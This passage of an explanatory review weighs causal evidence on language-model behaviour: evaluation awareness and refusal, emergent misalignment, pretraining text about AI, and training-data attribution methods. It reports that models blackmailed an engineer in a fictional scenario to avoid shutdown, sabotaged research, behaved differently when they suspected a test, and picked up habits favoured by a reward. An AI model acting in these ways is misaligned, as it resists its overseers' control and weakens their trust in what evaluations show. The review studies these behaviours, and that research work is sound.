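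A difference in models can't fully explain the first two results, because Kimi K2.5 was also among the eight models Knecht and colleagues tested. Only Qwen3-32B showed a noticeable shift on their safety benchmark when they inserted the statement a third of the way through. The effect size for every other model, including Kimi K2.5, was below 0.08.

The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation. Knecht and colleagues report that their safety and alignment benchmarks produced little unsafe behaviour. If a model already gives safe answers on 97 per cent of prompts, no statement can raise that rate by more than 3 percentage points. FORTRESS leaves more room for an increase, at least for Qwen3-32B, which refused only 34.7 per cent of the selected requests when its reasoning didn't mention a test.

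The estimands also differ, because the insertion result covers runs without a natural statement, whereas Aranguri and Bloom studied runs that had one. For the natural runs, Knecht and colleagues compared the majority answer on each prompt with and without the statement. If the statement raised the refusal rate on a prompt from 60 to 90 per cent, the majority answer would be a refusal both times, so the comparison would show no change. Averaging across models can also hide effects. On the political questions, one model's answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while others became more noncommittal.

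The effect of the inserted sentence depended on its position more than these averages show. At the very start of the reasoning, it moved political answers towards noncommittal ones by 11.3 points, but a third of the way through it had almost no effect. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and that later statements reflect it. This fits their data, though a later sentence may also have less influence because more of the surrounding reasoning supports a different answer.

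The two studies are therefore compatible if the statement matters mainly on borderline requests, or mainly when the model produces it unprompted. The evidence is too limited to choose between these explanations, but a researcher could test them by applying both edits to Kimi K2.5 on the same FORTRESS prompts.

### Different statements, different effects

Pooling all statements about testing assumes that they have the same effect. Zhuang and Aranguri tested this assumption. For each of 52 prompts, they took a run that contained no such statement, replaced one sentence of its reasoning and sampled 50 continuations. They tried 11 replacement sentences, five about capabilities and six about safety, and compared each with the generic sentence "The user is testing me."

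Ten of the 11 shifted compliance in the direction the researchers had predicted. They highlight a difference of 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. However, the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its results section, the safety sentences increased compliance, but according to its discussion, the capabilities sentences led to less refusal than the safety ones. The discussion matches the natural runs and the stated prediction, so the results section probably mislabels refusal as compliance.

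If so, a model that suspects its boundaries are being tested refuses more than one that suspects its skill is being tested. The average effect of the two kinds of suspicion could be close to zero even if each has a substantial effect. Researchers who make a claim about "adding evaluation awareness" therefore have to state which sentence they added, because the choice can change the direction of the result.

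Studies also differ in what they count as a statement of evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses separate labels for the belief that the user is testing the model and the belief that a question comes from an exam or benchmark. A model could recognise a well-known mathematics problem without concluding that anyone is checking its conduct.

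### Steering towards or away from awareness

Steering can in principle change awareness that the model never states. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, used probes to find activations associated with recognising a test, steered models towards or away from that recognition, and measured their performance on safety tasks. The FAR.AI talk describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced stated awareness and increased misaligned behaviour.

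These results support the claim that the direction affects safety behaviour, but not the claim that it does so by changing awareness, because a direction extracted from test and deployment prompts may overlap with one that produces refusal.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) illustrates how weakly an internal direction for evaluation awareness can be connected to a model's statements of that awareness. Across six models, the rank correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and how strongly the reply stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. There was little variation to predict, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies received the lowest score for stated awareness. Yet steering towards the evaluation side raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 in three models, so the direction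 can produce such statements even though its natural variation barely predicts them.

Researchers can also measure unstated awareness by training a model to react visibly to tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) experimented with models trained to believe that they should add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) when they are under evaluation. Extra type hints then indicate awareness even when the reasoning doesn't mention a test. This method works only for a deliberately trained reaction, so it can't show how an ordinary model's awareness affects refusal.

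### Separating the text from the neurons behind it

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how much of an effect on refusal passes through the model's stated evaluation awareness from how much takes other routes. Their main model was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with about 1.8 million MLP neurons. They also suppressed stated awareness in three versions of OLMo 3, but analysed its link with refusal only in QwQ-32B.

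To select neurons, Feng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use software tools. A second model marked the sentences in which QwQ-32B mentioned a test. For each neuron, they took its average activation on those sentences, subtracted its average on the rest of the reasoning, and divided the difference by the neuron's typical variation. They ranked the neurons by the absolute size of this score and selected between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top.

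Both averages came from the same runs, so differences between prompts couldn't have caused the ranking. Only three of the 147 marked sentences contained explicit refusal wording, which makes it less likely that the researchers had just selected neurons involved in refusing. The ranking is still an association, and they acknowledge that it may include neurons with several functions.

Feng and colleagues fixed each selected neuron at its average activation from the unmarked parts of the reasoning, while the model read the prompt and wrote its reasoning and answer. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, excluding the 50,000 with the highest scores. The rate of stated awareness was originally between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark, and fixing 5,000 selected neurons reduced it to at most 1.4 per cent. Fixing the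 random neurons had little effect. Scores on three tests of general ability didn't fall much either, although those tests were small.

#### Refusal without a statement

If the intervention affected refusal only by removing the statement, it should not change refusal in runs that never contained the statement. Feng and colleagues tested this on SorryBench, a set of requests a model might be expected to refuse. They kept 1,208 combinations of question and run in which QwQ-32B made no such statement, with or without the selected neurons fixed. Refusal fell from 0.565 to 0.464 when they fixed 30,000 selected neurons, and to 0.545 when they fixed random ones. The decrease was 10.1 percentage points, or 8.1 relative to the random control. Fixing 1,000 neurons barely changed refusal.

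This is good evidence that the neurons affect refusal by some route other than the statement. Selecting runs by whether a statement occurred could bias the comparison, but only four runs were excluded because a statement appeared under the intervention.

A comparison with steering supports the same conclusion, because steering and fixing neurons had about the same effect on refusal but left very different numbers of statements. On AgentHarm, steering away from awareness reduced refusal from 31.0 to 23.1 per cent, and the rate of the statement fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent. Fixing 10,000 neurons produced nearly the same refusal rate, 22.3 per cent, but the statement appeared in only 1.5 per cent of runs.

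The researchers also started the intervention just after a natural statement, and refusal didn't fall significantly. This test is uninformative about the separate effects of the text and the neurons because those runs refused about 94 per cent of the time, which left little room for either effect to appear.

#### Splitting the decrease

The selected neurons might affect refusal by producing the statement, by carrying awareness that the model doesn't state, or by writing directly to the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues extracted a refusal direction at each layer from the difference between average activations on refused and answered prompts. Between 0.37 and 0.60 per cent of the selected neurons were strongly aligned with it, compared with about 0.1 per cent of random neurons. Only 111 of the 30,000 were strongly aligned, so a small minority may account for much of the direct writing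 to the refusal direction.

To measure that route, they repeated the intervention but restored whatever it had changed along the refusal direction. If fixing the neurons would change a layer's output by (−3, 2) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), the modified intervention changes it by (0, 2) instead. Let A, B and C be the refusal rates with no intervention, the plain intervention and the modified one. Then

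B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

B − C is the effect of the change along the refusal direction. The researchers split C − A by whether the run had contained a statement when there was no intervention. The table shows 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal | Runs with a statement | Runs without a statement | Writing to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
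| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

These percentages are shares of the decrease across all SorryBench runs, whereas the fall from 0.565 to 0.464 comes from the runs without a statement and with 30,000 neurons fixed.

Feng and colleagues treat the first share, 4 to 10 per cent, as an upper bound on the effect of the text, because the intervention also weakened unstated awareness in those runs. The second share, 39 to 47 per cent, is an upper bound on the effect of unstated awareness, because it includes any other internal change the intervention caused. Both bounds assume that these additional changes don't increase refusal, since an increase would offset part of the effect being estimated.

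They present the third share, 48 to 57 per cent, as an estimate of a causal contribution. The estimate depends on the refusal direction they chose. Using one direction from layer 44 instead of a separate direction for each layer gave 35 and 55 per cent. The estimate also measures the direction's contribution after all the other changes are in place, so changing only the refusal component in an otherwise intact model could give a different answer if the routes interact.

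Awareness may still contribute to the third share of the decrease. For example, a neuron might become active because the model recognises a test, and then write to the refusal direction. Recognition would then have affected refusal, but the calculation would assign its effect to the third route. Separating this effect from those that don't depend on awareness would require evidence about what activates the neuron on ordinary prompts, as well as what it writes.

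The results also separate a statement's effect in the runs where it occurs from its contribution across all runs. QwQ-32B mentioned a test in 108 of 1,320 runs, or about 8 per cent. With 20,000 neurons fixed, the first share is 5 per cent of 9.3 points, which is about half a point averaged over all runs. The same effect is about 6 points when averaged over only the runs with a statement. Both figures are estimated bounds, and the interval includes zero.

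Anyone who suppresses evaluation awareness to estimate how a model would behave in deployment has to decide which refusals to preserve. On SorryBench, QwQ-32B refused 59.7 per cent of requests without intervention. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered the rate to 54.0 per cent, or to 57.3 per cent with the refusal component restored. Neither of these lower figures measures the model's behaviour in deployment. Feng and colleagues recommend restoring the refusal component because otherwise the intervention may remove refusals that don't depend on the model suspecting a test.

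## Adding and removing training data

Ablation, steering and edits to the chain of thought all start from a finished model. A researcher can also change the training data, train another model and compare the two. Adding a certain kind of data to an experimental model's training set tests whether that data can produce a behaviour. To find out how much of a particular model's behaviour is due to the data its developer used, the researcher has to estimate how that model would have behaved without the data.

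### Emergent misalignment

Developers usually train a language model first on a large body of general text (*pretraining*) and then on smaller, more targeted datasets (*fine-tuning*). Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the resulting model talked about killing people and taking over the world when asked unrelated questions, although the fine-tuning examples contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that they had selected because the results were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

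Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on secure code. It did not become misaligned in this way. The difference between the two models is the effect of replacing secure answers with insecure ones. In another control, they kept the insecure code but added an educational context to the requests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on this version write insecure code about as often as the original ones, but aren't broadly misaligned by default. Insecure code therefore has this effect only in some contexts. The educational version doesn't remove the tendency completely, though, because a small fraction of these models' answers were misaligned when they were told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity".

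Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on secure or insecure code, had it complete 240 neutral sentences three times each, and used a second model to score every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code increased misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on this test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in only one run.

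The effect also depended on the training procedure. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap between the secure and insecure versions was not statistically significant after 8 of 40 steps, when the model had already learned 93.3 per cent of the coding task. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 3 per cent of its default shrank the gap from 2.38 points to 0.56. A claim about the effect of training on insecure code is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the learning rate and the length of training.

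The format of training data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as computer code, so that a wrong answer about blood donation became a function containing the same wrong rule. Across such comparisons, training on the code versions produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. The test questions resembled requests for advice more than requests for code, which may explain part of the difference.

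Li, Dai and colleagues also found that they could predict which prompts the fine-tuning would affect. They measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model lay from the average for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's replies averaged −0.73 at the best layer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. These are associations, and one possible confounder is how open-ended a prompt is. For three of the four datasets that Li, Dai and colleagues checked, more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data.

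### Text about AI in pretraining

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave that way. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

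Blocklists removed text about AI from one model's training data, and repeated samples of the remaining text replaced it. The pretraining filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the data. Two other models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and film summaries, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems in these documents chose misaligned actions in one set and aligned actions in the other.

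The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training, the stage that turns a model into a chat assistant.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
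|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned-AI documents had the largest effect, which extended to questions the documents didn't match. The evidence that misaligned-AI documents do harm is weaker, because they raised the misalignment score by only 6 points on matching questions and not at all on the others. The researchers averaged over both orders of the two answer options, so a model that ignored the options' content would score 50 per cent. A score of 51 per cent may therefore reflect indifference between the options more than a preference for misaligned ones.

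After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added aligned-AI documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model with added misaligned-AI documents now chose it less often than the unfiltered one, so later training can reverse a pretraining effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But they had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their error bars cover variation in prompt wording, not between runs.

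### Adding text is not the reverse of removing it

An experiment that adds data measures the effect of having more than the training set already contains. How much the existing data contributes to a deployed model's behaviour depends instead on the effect of removing all of it. In the pretraining experiments, adding misaligned-AI documents raised the score by 6 and 0 points on the two sets of questions, while removing text about AI lowered it by 14 and 18 points. The two changes aren't exact opposites, because the researchers added synthetic stories of misconduct but removed most text about AI, favourable or not. Still, the results are what we would expect if the text about AI in ordinary web data already had most of the influence that such text can have.

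Based on the filtered model, about 14 of the 45 points depended on having text about AI in the data instead of more of the other text. This estimate is for a 6.9-billion-parameter model before post-training. Applying it to a deployed model requires assuming that a larger model with different pretraining text and much more fine-tuning would respond in the same way. The emergent misalignment results give reason to doubt this, since the same insecure code affected some models and not others.

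An experiment that reduces a behaviour by adding data is even weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from. Antihistamines relieve hay fever even though a lack of them doesn't cause it. Similarly, the 36-point drop from adding aligned-AI documents doesn't show that 36 points of the original score came from text about misaligned AI.

### Two developers' explanations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Its safety training might have encouraged blackmail by accident, other parts of its training might have generalised badly, or gaps in the safety training might have left the model to fall back on tendencies from pretraining.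 They now think the third explanation is largely responsible, and that the tendencies most likely came from science fiction. They offer several kinds of evidence:

- In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- When the company ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misalignment fell only slightly and then levelled off, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter post with the same title.
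- Training on stories about well-behaved AI, together with documents about the constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

The first two results fit the idea that safety training failed to cover the scenario. The third shows that added text can reduce blackmail. None of the three experiments removed science fiction from pretraining. Other data worked at least as well as the stories. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the average misalignment rate on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. If very different additions all help, we can't identify the original cause from the success of one of them.

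When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, misaligned choices became less common, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. But their experiment used a far smaller model and two-option questions. A more direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in the suspected text, give them the same post-training, and run both on the blackmail scenario.

Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Press coverage sometimes stated the claim more firmly, as in the Euronews headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). The outlet Silicon Canals published a correction on 3 October 2026 because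 it had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives better evidence about a more trivial habit, the increasing mention of goblins and gremlins in OpenAI models' metaphors. Replies written under an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that contained them.

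That comparison doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. Playful answers might have scored well for other reasons and happened to contain more goblins. Either way, training would have reinforced answers that mention goblins, which is enough to explain the habit under the Nerdy personality. As goblin mentions rose under that personality during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread, possibly because model outputs were reused as training data. It found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

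OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered training data containing the words, but it began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after it retired the Nerdy personality, but this changed the model's instructions, not its training. The evidence is therefore stronger for a specific route from reward to behaviour than for any estimate of how many goblin mentions the reward caused.

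### Leaving out one document

The simplest counterfactual about training data concerns a single example. Let f(D) be some output of a model trained on dataset D, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer. The *leave-one-out effect* of example z is:

f(D) − f(D without z)

Suppose ten near-copies of a web page say that a bridge opened in 1931, and no other document mentions the date. Suppose also, for illustration, that a model trained on k of these copies answers "1931" with probability 1 − 0.5^k.

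| Copies in the training data | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

Removing one copy lowers the probability by about 0.001, so the model still answers "1931". The leave-one-out effect is the same for every copy, and the ten effects add up to only about 0.01. Removing all ten copies lowers the probability by 0.999 and changes the answer. The copies are redundant, like components that can each produce an output alone.

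The example also shows that adding data can be misleading. Adding the page to a model that was never trained on it raises the probability by 0.5, about 500 times the leave-one-out effect in the full dataset. Both measurements are correct, but neither gives the page's total contribution to the finished model. To measure that, a researcher has to remove the whole group, and must first decide whether it includes paraphrases, translations and pages that quote the original.

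### Influence functions

Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly would mean training one new model per example. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought from statistics into machine learning, estimate the effects from the original model alone. They usually predict the change in *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is. As Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain, when a researcher removes example z from a dataset of N examples:

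Change in loss on a test example ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase that loss fastest, which is roughly where they would move without z pulling them back.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the predicted movement small in directions where the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place, and large where they don't.
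- ∇L(test) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in loss on the test example.
- 1/N is the weight of one example in the average.

Suppose a model's only parameter is the number it predicts, θ, and its loss on a value x is ½(θ − x)². Training on the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives their average, θ = 5. To predict the effect of removing 8, we need the gradient on it, 5 − 8 = −3, and the Hessian, which is 1. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and by the number of training values, 4, gives a predicted change in θ of −0.75. Retraining on the other three values gives θ = 4, a change of −1. On a test value of 1, the gradient is 5 − 1 = 4, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 4 × 0.75 = 3. It actually falls by 3.5.

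The error shrinks as the dataset grows. If 100 training values average 5, removing an 8 changes θ by −0.0303, and the formula predicts −0.03. The formula works well in such cases because the loss has a single lowest point and removing one example moves that point only slightly. A neural network's loss usually has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them.

Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts, and found that three of them account for most of it:

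1. Retraining starts from random parameters and may reach a different solution. The formula describes a small movement away from the existing one.
2. Researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it. This *damping* has the effect of holding the parameters close to their trained values.
3. If the original training stopped early, much of the change after retraining may come from further training and have nothing to do with z.

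The other two parts, the error from treating a curve as a straight line and the error from approximate computation, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks tested.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity: how the finished network's behaviour would change if someone adjusted it to do worse on z while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. They call the result of this adjustment the *proximal Bregman response function*. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still uses it.

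A high influence score is useful for finding mislabelled examples or passages closely connected to an answer, but it doesn't measure how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on them. An early document might have affected what the model learned from thousands of later ones, and a small adjustment at the end of training would not undo that effect.

### Datamodels

*Datamodels*, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, use actual retraining. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records one output from each, and fits an equation that predicts the output from the subset:

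f ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

Here w₁ is 1 if the subset contains example 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the other w's. The coefficient a₁ is the change in the output from including example 1, averaged over random choices of the rest of the data. It is a different estimand from the leave-one-out effect, which keeps all the rest of the data in place. The bridge example shows how much this difference matters.

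| Estimate | For one copy | For all ten, by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Slope of the curve at ten copies, as in an influence function | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Datamodel, each subset containing half the data | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| Datamodel, each subset containing a tenth of the data | 0.32 | 3.2 |

The true effect of removing all ten copies is 0.999. A datamodel reveals more of the redundancy because many random subsets contain few or no copies. But its coefficients depend on subset size, and with small subsets they add up to 3.2, even though a probability can't change by more than 1. The coefficients can't be used as shares of credit unless the researcher has a reason to care about one particular subset size.

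### Noise between training runs

Training a model twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary at random. In the experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code widened the alignment gap in Llama-3.1-70B by 2.06 points in one run and by a statistically insignificant 0.99 in the other.

Such noise can hide a small effect. Suppose removing some documents lowers a model's misalignment rate from 45 to 43 per cent on average, and runs on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 3 points (invented figures). If a researcher trains one model with the documents and one without, the difference has a standard error of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, about twice the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take 72 runs of each kind.

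Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that this noise also creates two estimands: how models trained this way would change on average if the dataset were different, and how one specific model would have turned out. Methods that predict the average can't predict the random variation around it. To study a specific model, Ilyas and Engstrom hold the starting parameters and data order fixed, and remove an example by giving it a weight of zero. The output then depends only on the example weights.

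Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the output responds to a tiny change in each example's weight. It then assumes the response stays linear until the weight reaches zero. The calculation avoids the problem Bae and colleagues identified because it follows the actual training process instead of adjusting the finished model.

Researchers tested MAGIC by deleting random parts of the training data, retraining the models and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. With 1 per cent of the data deleted, the rank correlation between them was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the deletions approached 20 per cent of the data,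 because MAGIC assumes a linear response and the true response is curved.

These predictions of retraining are much better than those of earlier methods, but they have limits as evidence about deployed models. The Gemma result covers only the model's fine-tuning data, not its pretraining data. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard ones don't until researchers modify them.

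Random deletions are also a weak test of whether a method accounts for redundant data. A random deletion of 1 per cent of the data would include all ten copies of the bridge page about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so a method could score almost perfectly and still predict almost no effect from removing every copy. Researchers can check this directly by deleting all the copies and retraining the model. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of processor time for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which is why some researchers look for estimates that rely on how training happened to proceed and require no retraining.

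## Natural experiments in training

Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026). Few researchers can repeat that training once, let alone for every question about the training data. One extra run may also not be enough to answer a question. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private text, shows that comparing two models trained on random halves of a dataset gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect of including a passage.

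In a *natural experiment*, something other than the researcher assigns the cause in a way that allows a fair comparison. Ordinary training includes such assignments. A random shuffle determines when the model sees each passage, and a preset vocabulary size determines which word fragments get their own token. Researchers can use these assignments to form comparison groups within a single run.

### Frequent facts and correct answers

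*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports an association between models' accuracy on trivia questions and the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that failures on rare knowledge have persisted while larger models improved on average.

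Several confounders could produce this pattern:

- Questions about rare facts may be harder for other reasons.
- A famous subject also appears in many documents that don't mention the answer, and these may help the model to work it out.
- A common answer, such as London, is easier to guess.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the first explanation by measuring people's accuracy on a second set of questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they could see the background text, so this shows that the answers were easy to look up, not that they were easy to recall. The evidence against the other two explanations is better. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, model accuracy no longer correlated with how often either one appeared.

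The researchers then trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, the first on C4, a large collection of English web text. For the second, they sampled 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30 per cent of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the full C4, but only a little on questions with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

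This test supports a causal claim that the association could not, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training would have affected accuracy on those questions too. They could have subtracted the change in accuracy on questions whose documents stayed in the data, which would have removed the effect of shorter training if it was the same for both groups of questions.

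### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this subtraction *difference-in-differences*. Researchers can also use it within a single run, if the developer has saved copies of the model during training (*checkpoints*) and kept some text out of the training data. As an example with invented figures, suppose a researcher records the average log-probability that a model gives to two sets of passages, before and after the model trains on one set.

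| Passages | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training batch | −100 | −92 | +8 |
| Held out | −110 | −105 | +5 |

The estimated effect of training on the batch is 8 − 5 = 3, which makes a typical passage about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). Comparing the two sets only after training would give 13, because the held-out passages were harder to predict from the start. Comparing the batch before and after training would give 8, of which 5 comes from the model's general improvement.

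Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use this design to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that passage. For passages used at step g and a model saved at step c:

Effect = [Y_c(trained) − Y_{g−1}(trained)] − [Y_c(held out) − Y_{g−1}(held out)]

Y_c is the average log-probability at step c, and g − 1 is the last step before the model sees the passages.

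The formula identifies the effect under two assumptions. The first is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens, which is hard to dispute. The second, called *parallel trends*, is that without training on the batch, its log-probability would have changed by the same amount as that of the held-out text (a rise of 5 in the example). The two sets may start at different levels, so the assumption can hold even if the developer removed duplicates only from the training data.

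Parallel trends would fail if the batch was computer code and the model was improving quickly at code. If the batch would have gained 8 anyway, the true effect would be zero, but the estimate would still be 3. A random shuffle makes such a batch unlikely. Researchers can also check whether the two sets moved together before step g, although this doesn't prove they would have kept doing so.

### What the Pythia models memorised

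Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose checkpoints and training data are public. They sampled 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 held-out ones, and recorded each passage's log-probability at 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the researchers treated all passages from one interval as if the model had seen them at the same time.

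The immediate effect of training on a passage was larger early in training than late. The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing detectable. By the end of the first pass, the effect was strongest for the most recent groups and no longer statistically significant for many of the earlier ones. The pattern in the largest model correlated well with those in models as small as 410 million parameters.

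The lack of significance doesn't mean that the models had forgotten everything, because with only about 100 sampled passages in each group, the test could have missed a small effect or a large effect on very few passages.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the timing. Large adjustments early in training would make the model learn a passage strongly but also overwrite what it had learned before. The experiment can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of position, because Pythia's training schedule set the learning rate at each position. The evidence supports the claim that position within this schedule affects memorisation, so the researchers' advice to put text that a model shouldn't memorise into early batches may not hold under a different schedule.

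The result also depends on the outcome measured. An earlier study of Pythia found that position had no effect, which Lesci and colleagues attribute to its different measure and statistics. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the word-for-word memorisation in the same model family happens early in training.

### A cut-off in the vocabulary

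Before a model reads text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. It might treat "hello" as one token, or as "he" and "llo". A second study, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much having its own token changes the probability that a model gives to a string of characters. Comparing all strings that have their own token with those that don't would be misleading, because common strings are more likely to get their own token.

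A popular method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters. It repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token and stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If a researcher lets it run past that point, it produces a list of the tokens that would have come next. With a limit of 32,000 merges, the pairs ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but only the first becomes a token. A *regression discontinuity* design compares cases just inside such a cut-off with cases just outside it:

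Effect at the cut-off = average outcome just inside − average outcome just outside

There are too few strings exactly at the cut-off to compare, so Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 around it and fitted

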